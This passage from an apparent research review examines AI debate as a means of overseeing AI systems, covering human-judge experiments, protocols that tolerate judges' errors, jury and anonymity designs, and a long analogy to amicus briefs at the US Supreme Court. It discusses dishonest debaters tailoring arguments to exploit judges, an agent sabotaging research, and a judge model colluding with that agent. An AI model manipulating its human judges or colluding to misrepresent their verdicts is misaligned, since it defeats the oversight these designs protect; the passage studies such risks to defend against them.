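The two groups started from different levels, and people who start below 50% can improve just by guessing again. With samples this small, chance could also explain the difference between final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8%. The pattern of changed answers is more convincing, because debate mostly changed the minds of people who were wrong. The published percentages imply that 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer switched after the debate (35%), compared with only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer (11%). In consultancy the rates were almost equal, at 41% and 44%. Consultants argued for the right answer about as often as the wrong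 one, so judges would produce roughly this pattern if they followed whichever answer the consultant argued for.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction spread to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a different question about the same development. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing.

### What the debaters knew about their judges

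None of the experiments with human judges gave the debaters a profile of the judge, but they differed in how much a debater could learn about the judge during the debate.

| Experiment | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy | What debaters could learn about the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | 84% | 74% | The judge's comments and probabilities after each round |
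| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% | Nothing in some debates, the judge's comments and questions in others |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | The judge's questions and comments |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | Nothing |

Michael and colleagues hid the participants' identities until each debate was over. The same small group debated for months, so some debaters may have learned roughly what their colleagues found convincing, but they did not know which colleague was judging. Carro and colleagues recorded every judge's beliefs but did not share them with the debaters.

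Khan and colleagues made the most direct comparison. In some debates the judge read a finished transcript, and in others the judge could comment and ask questions between rounds, which the debaters then saw. Accuracy was the same, so hearing from the judge gave neither the honest nor the dishonest debater a net advantage. But the judge could speak only twice, and the debaters had no training in how to use what they heard, so the experiment did not test a debater that has learned a person's habits over thousands of verdicts.

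High accuracy in untailored debates can't show what tailoring would do, because tailoring could widen or narrow the gap between the honest and dishonest debaters' persuasiveness. Carro and colleagues' rules illustrate this. They required each debater to argue consistently with a general position, such as that supersonic aircraft had or had not been developed. In a debate about American policy on such aircraft, the honest debater opened by explaining that Concorde had entered commercial service. The dishonest debater, who had not yet seen that argument, wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This stated the mistaken belief explicitly, so the honest debater could attack it even though neither debater knew whether the judge held it.

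Without that rule, a dishonest debater who knew that the judge held the belief could avoid mentioning it. Whether this would work probably depends on how firmly the judge holds the belief and whether the honest debater can produce evidence the judge will accept. Rahman and colleagues gave debaters profiles only of AI judges and left testing human judges to future work.

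## The case that protocols can tolerate judges' errors

Some researchers expect human judges to keep making systematic errors even when the opposing debater points them out, so they try to design debates that reach the right answer anyway. One proposal lets a debater overrule the judge on a small share of questions. Developers could also have several people judge each debate, or hide the judge's identity from the debaters.

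### A limited right to overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving described the overruling method in May 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that the judge wrongly answers at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody needs to know which questions those are. If ε is 2% and μ weights 1,000 questions equally, the judge could be wrong about any 20 of them, but no more.

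One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. Bob also chooses a set of questions, making up at most a fraction ε of μ, on which he can change the judge's answers to anything he likes. He can therefore damage Alice's argument at least as much as the judge's real errors could. If Alice still wins, her argument would have survived those errors wherever they fell.

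If Alice argues that a drug works and relies entirely on the judge's reading of one trial report, Bob can win by overruling the judge on that report. But if she offers 60 separate checks, and her conclusion follows whenever more than half of them succeed, Bob can overturn 20 and the other 40 still support it. Irving shows that, when both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if some argument for the statement is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

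This makes knowledge of the judge less useful to a dishonest Alice, because Bob can overrule the judge on the questions the judge gets wrong. But a dishonest Bob can also block true statements. An honest 100-step argument that fails if the judge gets one step wrong, like the one in the earlier 2% example, would lose every time. So Alice's loss doesn't show that the statement is false.

Bob can't write out the whole set, because it would have to cover every question anyone might ask the judge. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob instead of a list:

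1. The debaters receive the question.
2. The developers save a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and can ask it whether to overrule the judge on any given question. They reset it to the same state before each use.
3. They draw sample questions from μ and check that Cliff overrules the judge on no more than a fraction ε.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever the debate puts a question to the judge that Cliff would overrule, Bob sets the answer.

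Because of the resets, Cliff can't adapt its choices to how the debate is going. The third step needs no human judging, since it only counts how often Cliff overrules. But Cliff must work out in advance which questions will matter, which could be very hard. Irving considered building the set during the debate but did not see how, because different branches of an argument can lead to overlapping questions for the judge. The protocol is still a theoretical proposal, and Irving is unsure how far the result would hold for debaters with realistic limits.

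### Whether anyone can measure ε

In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that experiments can't verify ε where nobody knows the right answers.

Irving gave two replies. One was that a larger, more expert team could sometimes check a sample of the judge's answers. If the team checked 300 and found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that ε was below 1%, because a judge with a higher error rate would get all 300 right less than 5% of the time. But the team's own answers would have to be correct, and the sample would have to come from μ, which Irving admits is hard to know.

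Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. This would give Bob as much power as the system can tolerate, but it wouldn't reveal how often the judge is wrong. If the system stops being useful when ε is above 1% and the judge is wrong 3% of the time, Bob can't overrule all of the judge's errors. Irving concedes that this option "isn't amazing".

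Dai also doubted that many true statements have a robust enough argument. In Dai's analogy, the judge is an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule the judge on every one of them. The drug example has the same problem. Alice's 60 checks survive if μ covers 1,000 questions, but if it covers a million, Bob can overrule the judge on 20,000 and defeat all 60. Developers could choose a narrower μ, such as questions about clinical trials, but they would then need to know how often the judge is wrong about those questions. Irving's reply did not address the analogy.

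Irving's model treats the judge's answer as depending only on the question and on chance. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation can push their errors in a predictable direction. If so, ε depends partly on what the debaters do. A judge might be wrong on 1% of questions in a calm test but on 5% when the questions come from a debater who knows how to flatter that judge. Researchers who set ε at 2% based on the test would then underestimate the judge's errors in the debate. To get a reliable figure, they would have to measure the judge's errors while capable debaters were trying to cause them.

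### What a safety case requires of human judges

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI company that uses an AI agent in its own research. The main risk is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by producing false results. The developers must show that the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, and that a few mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm.

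In the proposed training, a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. Buhl and colleagues therefore require limits on how far people's judgements systematically depart from the truth and on how far the model's systematically depart from people's. They don't require a limit on random error, which tends to average out.

To test the human judges, they suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. They acknowledge that good results there might not carry over to fields without known answers, where researchers could check whether judges fall for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Their main worry about the imitating model is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent, so they would look for evidence that it can't. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest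 parts of the case to secure.

Under the plan, the developers would also hold several debates about each research paper the agent wrote, and use the paper only if it passed them all. If a judge passed a bad paper 10% of the time at random, only one bad paper in 1,000 would pass three debates. But if the judge consistently missed one kind of flaw, a paper with that flaw would pass no matter how many debates the developers held.

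Buhl and colleagues suggest improving human input by finding the right number and type of judges and by letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong. Both suggestions are relevant to tailored persuasion. Bob's right to overrule the judge is one form of blocking.

### Debate by jury

Voudouris proposes debate-by-jury, in which several people judge a debate together. A debater then needs more than one juror's vote, and an argument aimed at one juror's tastes may not persuade the others, or may even put them off.

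Suppose each juror chooses the wrong answer 20% of the time after an ordinary debate, jurors err independently, and the majority decides. The dishonest debater then finds an appeal that raises a juror's chance of error to 60%.

| Dishonest debater's argument | Wrong verdicts, single judge | Wrong verdicts, seven jurors |
|---|---|---|
| No special appeal | 20% | 3% |
| Appeal that works on one person | 60% | 7% |
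| Appeal that works on everyone | 60% | 71% |

The jury protects well against an appeal that works on only one juror. But when an appeal works on everyone, seven jurors do worse than a single judge, because each juror is more likely to be wrong than right and a majority vote makes a wrong verdict even more likely. A jury therefore gives debaters a reason to switch from tailored to general manipulation. They could also look for a belief that four of the seven jurors share, or write a separate passage for each juror, though a word limit would make that harder.

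The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that real votes are rarely independent, because voters see the same evidence and share ways of thinking even if they never talk to each other. For example, a lying witness who seems honest can leave every voter more likely to be wrong than right.

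In a debate, the jurors all read the same arguments, so one misleading argument can affect them all, much as a lying witness can mislead a whole jury. Developers could hold a separate debate for each juror, but then the debaters could tailor their arguments to that juror.

Statisticians describe the loss of independence with an effective number of jurors. If n jurors' errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the jury is worth as much as this many independent jurors:

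n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Seven jurors count as seven independent votes if their votes are uncorrelated, and as one if they are perfectly correlated. If the correlation, ρ, is 0.3, they count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.3), or 2.5. The denominator is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the average vote. As the jury grows, its effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, about 3.3 here, so even an unlimited number of extra jurors would add less than one independent vote.

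In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. In the main tests, the judges had to work out how two sentences were related, such as whether they contradicted each other, and together the nine were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. When all nine agreed on one set of questions, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Stable methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models mark answers as correct or incorrect and found that voting by three models improved accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

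People's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. However, Kohli counted whichever answer most of 100 people chose as correct, so the estimate leaves out mistakes that most people made, which are the ones general manipulation would exploit. Jurors' errors may also be more correlated in debates than on ordinary questions, because trained debaters could steer towards misconceptions that the jurors share.

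### How groups of human judges performed

In a 2026 experiment on unfamiliar technologies, Carro and colleagues collected people's individual answers, then formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. When the votes of more confident judges counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028).

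Most of this improvement came from the debate. In data pooled from the experiments, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after debate. Majority voting raised this by only about one percentage point, and confidence-weighted voting by about four. The difference between the two voting methods is two groups out of 72. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. The actual majority vote was right less often, but the sample is too small to show whether correlated errors were the cause.

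In half of the groups, most members started with a false general belief about the technology, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. With confidence weighting, these groups' accuracy rose from 19.4% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more often than right. In the other groups, where most members started with a true belief, accuracy after the debate was 86.1%. In the main debate experiment, individual judges with a false belief also finished at 44.4%, so grouping judges offered no obvious protection against a shared mistake.

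Confidence weighting works only if confident judges are usually right. In this experiment, judges who gave their confidence as at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time. But the debaters argued for fixed statements and weren't adapting to the jury. A debater who learned to make one juror feel certain of a wrong answer would gain more from a weighted vote than from an ordinary one.

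Discussion after the debate did not reliably improve judges' accuracy. Carro and colleagues had 127 people discuss the question in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward. Another 105 people each discussed the question with two AI models, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

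Discussion may also make jurors' errors more alike. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured this in AI models that discussed questions with one another without a judge. After twelve rounds, three models were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each model reconsidered its answer alone.

Carro and colleagues found a similar tendency to agree in AI juries. In three-member juries of copies of one model, jurors in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for jurors in the majority. Minority jurors with the right answer gave it up more often than those with the wrong answer corrected it. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member juries of different models playing people of different backgrounds. People may behave differently, but these results are a reason to collect jurors' votes before they talk to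 each other.

### Keeping debaters from knowing the judge

Developers could also prevent tailoring by withholding information about the judge, for example by having debaters finish writing their arguments before a lottery assigns a judge from a pool. Suppose the pool contains 40 people, and an appeal tailored to one of them raises that person's chance of choosing the debater's answer by 40 percentage points. If the appeal has no effect on the others, the debater's average chance of winning rises by only one point. If it lowers each of the others' chances by two points, the average falls by about one point. Training with randomly assigned judges should therefore favour arguments that work across the pool, though these might include tricks that work on everyone.

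A judge assigned late can't ask questions, so simple confusions can go uncorrected. Developers could let one person question the debaters and have another give the verdict, but the debaters could still learn from the questions what people like the judge tend to doubt.

Carro and colleagues in effect used late assignment, since they generated 200 debates in advance and then assigned people to topics at random, but they did not compare these with debates written for a known judge. Khan and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between judges who read finished transcripts and judges who questioned the debaters live, but that doesn't show how much late assignment would help against debaters trained to exploit what a judge says.

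Hiding the judge's identity and history keeps debaters from using the judge's past verdicts or published writing. Michael et al. and Carro et al. both withheld information about the judge, but neither experiment included a comparison group in which debaters had it. Rahman et al. made that comparison with AI judges and found that giving debaters a profile of the judge made little difference to accuracy.

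Anonymity protects judges less if they can speak, because their questions and comments reveal what they find convincing. It also doesn't stop a model from adapting to one person who gives every verdict in training.

Rotating judges would make it harder for the model to learn any one person's habits. If 40 people share 200 training debates equally, each decides only five. But judges must also stay anonymous, because a model that recognises a returning judge could build on what it learned before. Rotation also requires more people, who could be difficult to find if the questions need specialist judges.

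No experiment appears to have trained debaters with and without rotation, or compared late with early assignment of human judges when the debaters can adapt. AISI's list of open research questions includes confidence weighting, pooled ratings and discussion among raters, but not anonymity, rotation or late assignment.

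## Do amicus briefs change how judges vote?

The record of advocates trying to persuade judges whose preferences they know goes back much further in courts than in AI experiments. At the US Supreme Court, the same nine justices often sit together for years, their votes are public, and lawyers argue both sides of each case. Outsiders can also send the justices written arguments, called amicus briefs, and political scientists have studied for decades whether these briefs change votes. Tailoring a brief to a justice can work only if briefs influence justices at all.

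The comparison with AI debate is loose. Supreme Court cases have no answer key, so researchers can estimate whether briefs change votes but not whether they make the votes more accurate. Also, most of the studies count briefs or record who signed them without assessing the arguments.

### How a brief reaches the justices

"Amicus" is short for *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court, though most of these briefs openly urge the justices to rule for one side. During the decades the main studies cover, a private group needed either both parties' consent or the Court's permission to file, while federal and state governments needed neither. *Friends of the Court* (Collins, 2004) reports that the Court almost always gave permission. Unlike a debater, a group that files a brief cannot submit a reply to the other side.

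The first readers are often the justices' law clerks. For *Best Friends?*, Lynch (2004) interviewed 70 former clerks, and 83% said they had at least skimmed every brief. They read closely only those that seemed to add something new. One said that after six months in the job, a brief took 60 seconds. The clerks had many to read, as filings rose from about 531 briefs in the decade to 1955 to 4,907 in the decade to 1995. In *Assessing the Influence of Amici on Supreme Court Decision Making*, Mann and Fronk (2022) counted 4,500 filings in 386 cases from the 2013 to 2018 terms, or about 12 per case.

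### How much results differ when groups file briefs

Kearney and Merrill (2000), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court*, compiled the outcomes of 6,141 cases from the Court's 1946 to 1995 terms. When nobody filed an amicus brief, the petitioner, the side asking the Court to overturn a lower court's ruling, won 60% of the time. The petitioner usually has an advantage over the other side, the respondent, because the justices tend to take cases that they think the lower court got wrong.

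To see what amicus briefs added, Kearney and Merrill looked at cases in which every amicus brief supported the same side. They repeated the comparison without cases involving the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government at the Court and wins unusually often. The table gives the change in the petitioner's win rate from the usual 60%, in percentage points.

| Briefs filed, all for one side | All cases | Cases without the Solicitor General |
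|---|---|---|
| One for the petitioner | +7 | +7 |
| Two for the petitioner | +11 | +19 |
| Three or more for the petitioner | −1 | +9 |
| One for the respondent | −4 | −15 |
| Two for the respondent | −10 | −24 |
| Three or more for the respondent | −4 | 0 |

One or two unopposed briefs were associated with noticeably better results, but three or more did not reliably help. Some of the groups of cases are small; the 24-point drop, for example, comes from only 53.

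Kearney and Merrill also ran an analysis that separated out briefs from four frequent filers: the Solicitor General, the states, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. The advantage of having one or two extra briefs from anyone else was then no longer statistically significant. The apparent benefit of an extra brief may have come from having the support of an experienced filer, but there may also have been too few remaining cases to detect a difference.

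Other researchers had found almost no effect. Lynch reports that Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan matched 132 pairs of similar cases in which one litigant had amicus support and the other did not, and found only a trivial difference in success rates.

Collins analysed 4,836 cases from the 1953 to 1985 terms using a statistical model that adjusted for several other influences, including the litigants' resources, the Court's ideological leaning and whether the Solicitor General had filed a brief. In an otherwise typical case, the petitioner's estimated chance of winning was 71.8% with no briefs, 73.6% with one brief in its favour and 77.1% with three. One brief for the respondent lowered it to 69.4%, and three lowered it to 64.6%. If these estimates measure a real effect, one extra brief changes the winner in about one case in 50. A brief from the Solicitor General had a much larger effect,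 raising the petitioner's chance by about 15 points or lowering it by about 24, depending on which side it supported.

### Information or a show of support

A brief might change a vote by giving a justice useful information. It might also work by showing how many organisations care about the result, which could matter to justices who worry about public opinion or about Congress overriding them. Collins calls these the information hypothesis and the affected groups hypothesis.

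Several organisations can sign one brief, so the side with more briefs can have fewer supporters. In *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services*, a 1989 abortion case, 85 organisations supported the petitioners with 47 briefs, while 335 supported the respondents with 31. Such differences make it possible to test whether justices respond to arguments, in which case the number of briefs should matter more, or count supporters, in which case the number of organisations should.

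In the cases Collins studied, a side with more briefs did better, but the number of organisations signing them made no detectable difference. Collins concluded that the information in the briefs explained this better than the support they showed. Kearney and Merrill cautiously agreed, partly because a large advantage in support did not help the side that had it.

But Collins did not measure how much information the briefs contained. The test assumes that a side with more briefs gives the justices more arguments, or at least more ways of framing them. An earlier study offers some support, finding that more than 65% of briefs in the 1992 term included information missing from the parties' own briefs. Yet Collins acknowledges that the number of briefs could itself be a sign of how much groups care, because filing a brief costs much more than signing one. Lynch put the cost of a brief from a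 top Washington law firm at about $50,000.

In *Quality Over Quantity*, Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) tested whether the power of the groups signing briefs affected individual justices' votes from 1946 to 2001. They rated a group as powerful if it had signed briefs with many other well-connected groups. When one side had at least three more briefs than the other, the groups' power made no significant difference. In the much more common cases where the numbers were closer, a large increase in the power of the strongest conservative group lowered the chance of a liberal vote by about three percentage points. The same increase for the strongest liberal group raised it by about one point.

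That one-point average combines opposite responses from liberal and conservative justices. As the strongest liberal group went from the least to the most powerful, a fairly liberal justice's estimated chance of voting for the liberal side rose from 74% to 83%, while a fairly conservative justice's fell from 46% to 39%. Better arguments from powerful groups are an unlikely explanation for the drop among conservatives. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues think it more likely that some justices treat a famous liberal group's name as a sign of which side conservatives should oppose.

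*Friends You Can Trust*, a later study of the same court, develops this idea by comparing the position a group took in each case with its usual politics. Conservative groups' briefs had no detectable connection with votes when they argued for a conservative result, but when those groups argued for a liberal result, conservative justices were more likely to vote for it. In a case about police searches based on an anonymous tip about a gun, for instance, the National Rifle Association took the same side as the ACLU. A conservative justice could reasonably give that some weight, because the association does not usually side with criminal defendants. The name on a brief can therefore be useful information even to a justice who never reads the argument.

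### Which judges respond most

*Assessing the Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Roberts Court* (2018) examined 7,135 votes by individual justices in 793 decisions from the 2005 to 2014 terms. It found a connection between briefs and votes among justices of all ideological positions. The connection was only slightly stronger among moderates, so knowing only that a justice is a moderate would give an advocate little help in choosing whom to target.

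In *Judges and Friends*, a 2015 study of federal appeals courts, Collins and Wendy Martinek found that conservative judges responded to the number of briefs on either side, but liberal judges did not. At the Supreme Court, by contrast, powerful liberal groups seemed to put conservative justices off. The studies used different measures in different courts, so they don't necessarily conflict, but they don't support a simple rule about which kind of judge is easiest to influence.

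Job security may also affect how judges respond to briefs. *Lobbying Justice(s)?* (Kane, 2017) used more than 14,000 votes in three areas of law to compare state supreme court judges who must win competitive elections to keep their seats with those who keep them by other methods. In complex areas, the results mostly supported the information explanation, but in politically contentious areas, judges who faced competitive elections seemed to respond to briefs in ways more closely tied to re-election and campaign fundraising.

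If that is right, a brief can influence an elected judge without persuading the judge of anything, because it shows what a potential donor or opponent wants. A debater could exploit the same weakness in a judge with a personal stake in the answer, such as an employee deciding whether their company's product is safe.

### Borrowing a brief's words

Briefs can also influence the written opinion explaining the Court's decision. *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content* (Collins, Corley and Hamner, 2015) compared 2,016 briefs with 229 majority opinions from the 2002 to 2004 terms, using software designed to catch student plagiarism. The software looked for shared strings of at least six words and allowed for small edits. In a case about when a company's shareholder-directors count as its employees, the majority opinion repeated a test from the federal government's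 brief almost word for word.

On average, 2.7% of an opinion's language matched any given amicus brief, though about a fifth of the briefs had no matching language. Earlier studies found larger overlaps with the parties' own briefs (9.8%) and the lower courts' opinions (4.3%). Collins, Corley and Hamner read 1,032 of the matching phrases in context and found only seven in passages that rejected the brief's argument.

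The filer's identity mattered here too. With the briefs' clarity and length held constant, opinions shared 135% more language with the Solicitor General's briefs than with other filers' briefs. They shared 24% more with briefs from private groups that clerks had named as worth special attention. Ideological agreement between a brief and the justice writing the opinion had a much smaller effect, about 4% for a typical difference in agreement, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

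Opinions also shared more language with amicus briefs that repeated the arguments of the party they supported. Psychologists have found that repetition can make a claim seem truer, and Collins, Corley and Hamner suggest that this may have happened to the justices. A simpler possibility is that the justices copied from the party's brief, since the software will also match a copied sentence to every amicus brief that contains it.

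Shared wording between a brief and an opinion doesn't show that the brief changed a vote, because a justice may decide first and look for supporting material afterwards. Feldman raises this possibility in *How academic briefs shape Supreme Court decisions* for 103 scholars' briefs that the Court cited between its 2015 and 2024 terms. Kearney and Merrill found that cited briefs were no more likely to be on the winning side than uncited ones. In AI debate, influence over how the judge explains a verdict would affect training only if developers used the explanations as well as the verdicts.

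### Why briefs may not be the cause

All the studies of votes share a weakness because groups choose where to file. If they prefer cases they expect to win, or if strong cases attract more briefs for other reasons, the side with more briefs will win more often even if no justice reads them.

Suppose petitioners have a strong argument in 100 cases and win 80% of them, and have a weak argument in another 100 and win 40%. Groups file briefs supporting the petitioner in 60 of the strong cases and only 20 of the weak ones, but the briefs don't change any result. Petitioners with a supporting brief would win 56 of 80 cases (70%), and those without one would win 64 of 120 (53%), so the briefs would seem to add 17 percentage points even though they had no effect.

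The error can also make useful briefs look useless, because groups may file to rescue a side with a weak argument or a poor lawyer. Groups also have reasons to file that have little to do with winning. *Influence of Amicus Curiae Activity in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Black, 2018), which studied cases from 2003 to 2010, found that groups chose cases strategically, partly to sustain their own organisations. A group might file in a hopeless case to show its members that it is fighting for them.

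Kearney and Merrill compared cases with and without the Solicitor General and accounted for other frequent filers, but they had no measure of how strong each side's argument was. Songer and Sheehan matched similar cases, but matching helps only with differences that researchers can observe.

To test whether groups were backing likely winners, Collins removed the briefs from the model and used the remaining information to predict who would win each case. Predicted winners had an average of 0.619 briefs and predicted losers 0.615, so groups did not seem to favour likely winners. But the test depends on the quality of the predictions. Even with the briefs included, the model identified the right winner only 67.1% of the time, and always guessing the petitioner would have been right 65.1% of the time. A lawyer who had studied the case could probably judge its strength much better than the model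 could.

Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues adjusted for each justice's ideology, the litigants' resources and the direction of the lower court's ruling. Even so, conservative justices may appear to react against powerful liberal groups only because those groups concentrate on cases that divide the Court along ideological lines, where conservative justices would have voted against the liberal side anyway. The Roberts Court study made similar adjustments, so the same objection applies to it.

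*Friends You Can Trust* found that many kinds of amicus brief did not correlate with justices' votes. If groups and justices were only reacting to the same features of a case, one would expect most kinds to correlate. This makes a common cause less likely but does not rule it out. For example, the same unusual feature of a case might lead the National Rifle Association to side with the ACLU and also appeal to conservative justices.

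None of these studies had random, or even nearly random, assignment of briefs to cases, so none can show that briefs caused the votes. A small average effect is plausible, since several studies found one after making different adjustments. The larger differences in Kearney and Merrill's table are much less convincing as estimates of a brief's effect.

### Useful information and manipulation

A justice who changes a vote after learning something relevant from a brief has not been manipulated. In Lynch's interviews, 56% of the former clerks said that briefs helped most in technical or obscure areas, such as tax, patents and pensions. One clerk said of tax and pension cases with billions of dollars at stake, "We didn't know anything about that." Some clerks thought briefs were least useful in constitutional cases, where the justices needed less help with the law and often already had strong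 views. A brief that explains how a pension rule would work in practice helps the justices in the way an honest debater should help a judge who lacks expertise.

Other findings suggest ways a dishonest debater could influence a judge. Clerks paid more attention to briefs by prominent lawyers and academics. This saves time if reputation is a good guide to quality, but it would also help a debater who could imitate the signs of expertise. Repetition may also make justices more receptive to an argument, and if it does, it would help false claims as well as true ones. Neither finding shows that a brief led a justice to the wrong decision, because the studies have no independent measure of which decisions were right.

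Useful information can also mislead if it all comes from one side. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Court considered whether to let psychotherapists keep their patients' disclosures out of federal court proceedings. Fourteen briefs supported this protection, most of them from professional associations that stood to benefit, and none opposed it. The Court granted it. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that no self-interested organisation was devoted to the pursuit of truth in the federal courts.

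Kearney and Merrill found no other case with such a lopsided set of briefs in their 50 years of data, but groups' ability to file still varies widely. ProMarket's *The Robust Impact of Judicial Lobbying on the Development of Business Law* (2024) describes a study of business law that found the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had filed 77 briefs, more than twice as many as any other group. AI debate gives both sides an advocate and usually equal space, so a judge is less likely to hear only from the side that can afford to present its evidence.

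## Does writing for a particular judge work better?

Lawyers often assume that an argument works better when written for the judge whose vote matters most. The legal journalist Jeffrey Toobin described advocacy at the US Supreme Court as "all about pandering to Justice Anthony Kennedy", who was the swing vote between four liberal and four conservative colleagues. According to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *How to Win Justice Kennedy's Vote* (2017), this mostly meant talking about the First Amendment, which protects free speech and was a favourite subject of Kennedy's. A 2018 list of tips for lawyers in the magazine *Litigation*, with a federal appeals judge's chambers as its contact address, recommends tailoring arguments to an apparent swing judge and suggests mentioning a judge's own opinions when answering that judge's questions.

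Researchers have a harder time finding out whether tailoring a brief to one judge wins votes, because nobody files both a brief written for Kennedy and a general one in the same case. They have to infer the effect from patterns across many cases.

### A formula for the best brief

In *The Utility of Text* (2014), Sim, Routledge and Smith treat an amicus brief as an attempt to win as many votes as possible. They start from ideal points, which are estimates, based on past votes, of where each justice stands on a scale of opinion. In the simplest version, the chance that justice j votes for the petitioner is:

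σ(a + ψⱼb)

Here ψⱼ is the justice's ideal point, a is how attractive the petitioner's side is to everyone, and b is how strongly the case divides the justices along the scale. The logistic function, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), turns the result into a probability.

A justice can be conservative about crime and liberal about free speech, so a later version by Benjamin Lauderdale and Tom Clark gives each justice a separate position on each topic. Sim and colleagues used software to sort the language of the briefs into 30 topics. They write θ for the mix of topics in the two parties' own briefs, which they treat as the facts of the case, and Δ for the mix in an amicus brief. The author of the amicus brief chooses Δ to make this as large as possible:

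Σⱼ σ(a + ψⱼ · (bθ + cΔ)) − (ξ/2)‖Δ − θ‖²

The first part adds up the nine justices' chances of voting for the author's side to get the expected number of votes. The number c measures how strongly the brief's topics affect votes. The second part is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the brief's topics and the case's. It represents the effort of reframing a case and the price of lawyers who can do it, and ξ sets its size.

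Suppose a case is half about topic A and half about topic B, and the author considers a brief that is 80% about A. With ξ set to 1, as in the study, the penalty is ½ × (0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.09 of a vote. If the change adds 0.4 to the number inside σ for every justice, a justice who had a 50% chance of voting for the author's side now has a 60% chance. That is a gain of 0.10 of a vote, which is more than the penalty. A justice at 95% moves only to 97%, and one at 5% only to 7%, so each adds about 0.02 of a vote.

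The gain from writing slightly more about a topic is p(1 − p) × ψ × c for each justice, where p is the justice's current chance of voting for the author's side and ψ is the justice's position on that topic. p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an undecided justice but less than 0.05 for one whose chance is 5% or 95%. The best brief therefore concentrates on topics where undecided justices hold strong views that favour the author. The author keeps shifting text towards these topics until the extra votes no longer justify the drawbacks of shifting more.

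The formula assumes the author already knows the justices' positions. It also treats a persuasive brief and a foolish one as identical if they cover the same topics in the same proportions. Sim and colleagues left out any response from the other side because modeling how each side anticipates the other would be very complicated. That is a serious omission for AI debate, where the opponent's reply is supposed to protect the judge.

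### How well the formula predicted votes

Sim and colleagues fitted their model to 2,074 cases from the Court's 1990 to 2012 terms and 7,258 amicus briefs, then tested it on cases they had held back. The model can divide the justices into two camps but can't identify which party each camp supports, so they scored it on pairs of justices. Nine justices make 36 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs for which the model correctly predicted whether the two would vote together.

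| Method of prediction | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Assume every decision is unanimous | 71.4% |
| One ideal point per justice | 58.3% |
| Separate ideal points for each topic | 67.1% |
| The same, plus the topics of amicus briefs | 69.0% |
| The same, plus the assumption that authors write to win votes | 74.2% |

Assuming that every decision is unanimous scores well because many are, and even in a 5–4 decision it gets 16 of the 36 pairs right. The full model's lead of 2.8 percentage points is about one more correct pair per case.

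The last step in the table, from 69.0% to 74.2%, suggests that lawyers' choices of topic help predict how the justices will divide. But those choices may not have changed any votes. Experienced lawyers may know which arguments the justices already favour and write about those. The briefs could then help a forecaster even if no justice read them.

Sim and colleagues also used the model to design briefs for *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the 2012 case about President Obama's health-care law. The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB) objected to the law's requirement that most people have health insurance. The government defended the requirement as a regulation of interstate commerce. In the model, seven of the nine justices would have leaned towards the NFIB if nobody had filed an amicus brief. The briefs supporting the NFIB pushed the liberal justices further away, while those supporting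 the government pulled Kennedy towards its side.

They then calculated the best single brief for each side, considering only two topics. A supporter of the NFIB should spend about 70% of a brief on the individual mandate, which would win an expected 5.2 votes. A supporter of the government should spend 80% on interstate commerce, for an expected 4.7 votes.

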